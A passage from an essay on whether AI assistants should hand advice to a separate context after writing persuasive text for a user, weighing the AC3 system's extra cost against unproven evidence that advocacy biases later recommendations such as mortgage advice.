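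AC3 also needs two or three additional model calls for each turn it analyses. That is a minor expense for one mortgage question, but a large one for a company that would have to run it on every conversation, most of which never contain a persuasive essay. A cheaper system would use a separate adviser only when a user commissions one-sided text and then asks for a recommendation. It would have to recognise the switch from advocacy to advice, and predicting when the history matters is hard. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when GPT-5 would prefer a reply written with the full history, and it performed only modestly.

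The strongest reason to be cautious about separating the roles is that nobody seems to have shown that arguing one side biases a model's later advice on ordinary questions. The Putin experiments measured an older model's ratings of a politician, and the work on context pollution measured errors. A current model, given a user's income and plans, may well recommend the same mortgage whether or not it has just written an essay. If so, separation would make the service slower and less informed for no benefit.

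This argument matters more for companies than for individual users. Someone choosing a mortgage can open a new chat and type in five facts in a couple of minutes, which is worth doing even if the risk of biased advice is low. A company deciding whether to build a separate adviser can first measure carryover on its own product.
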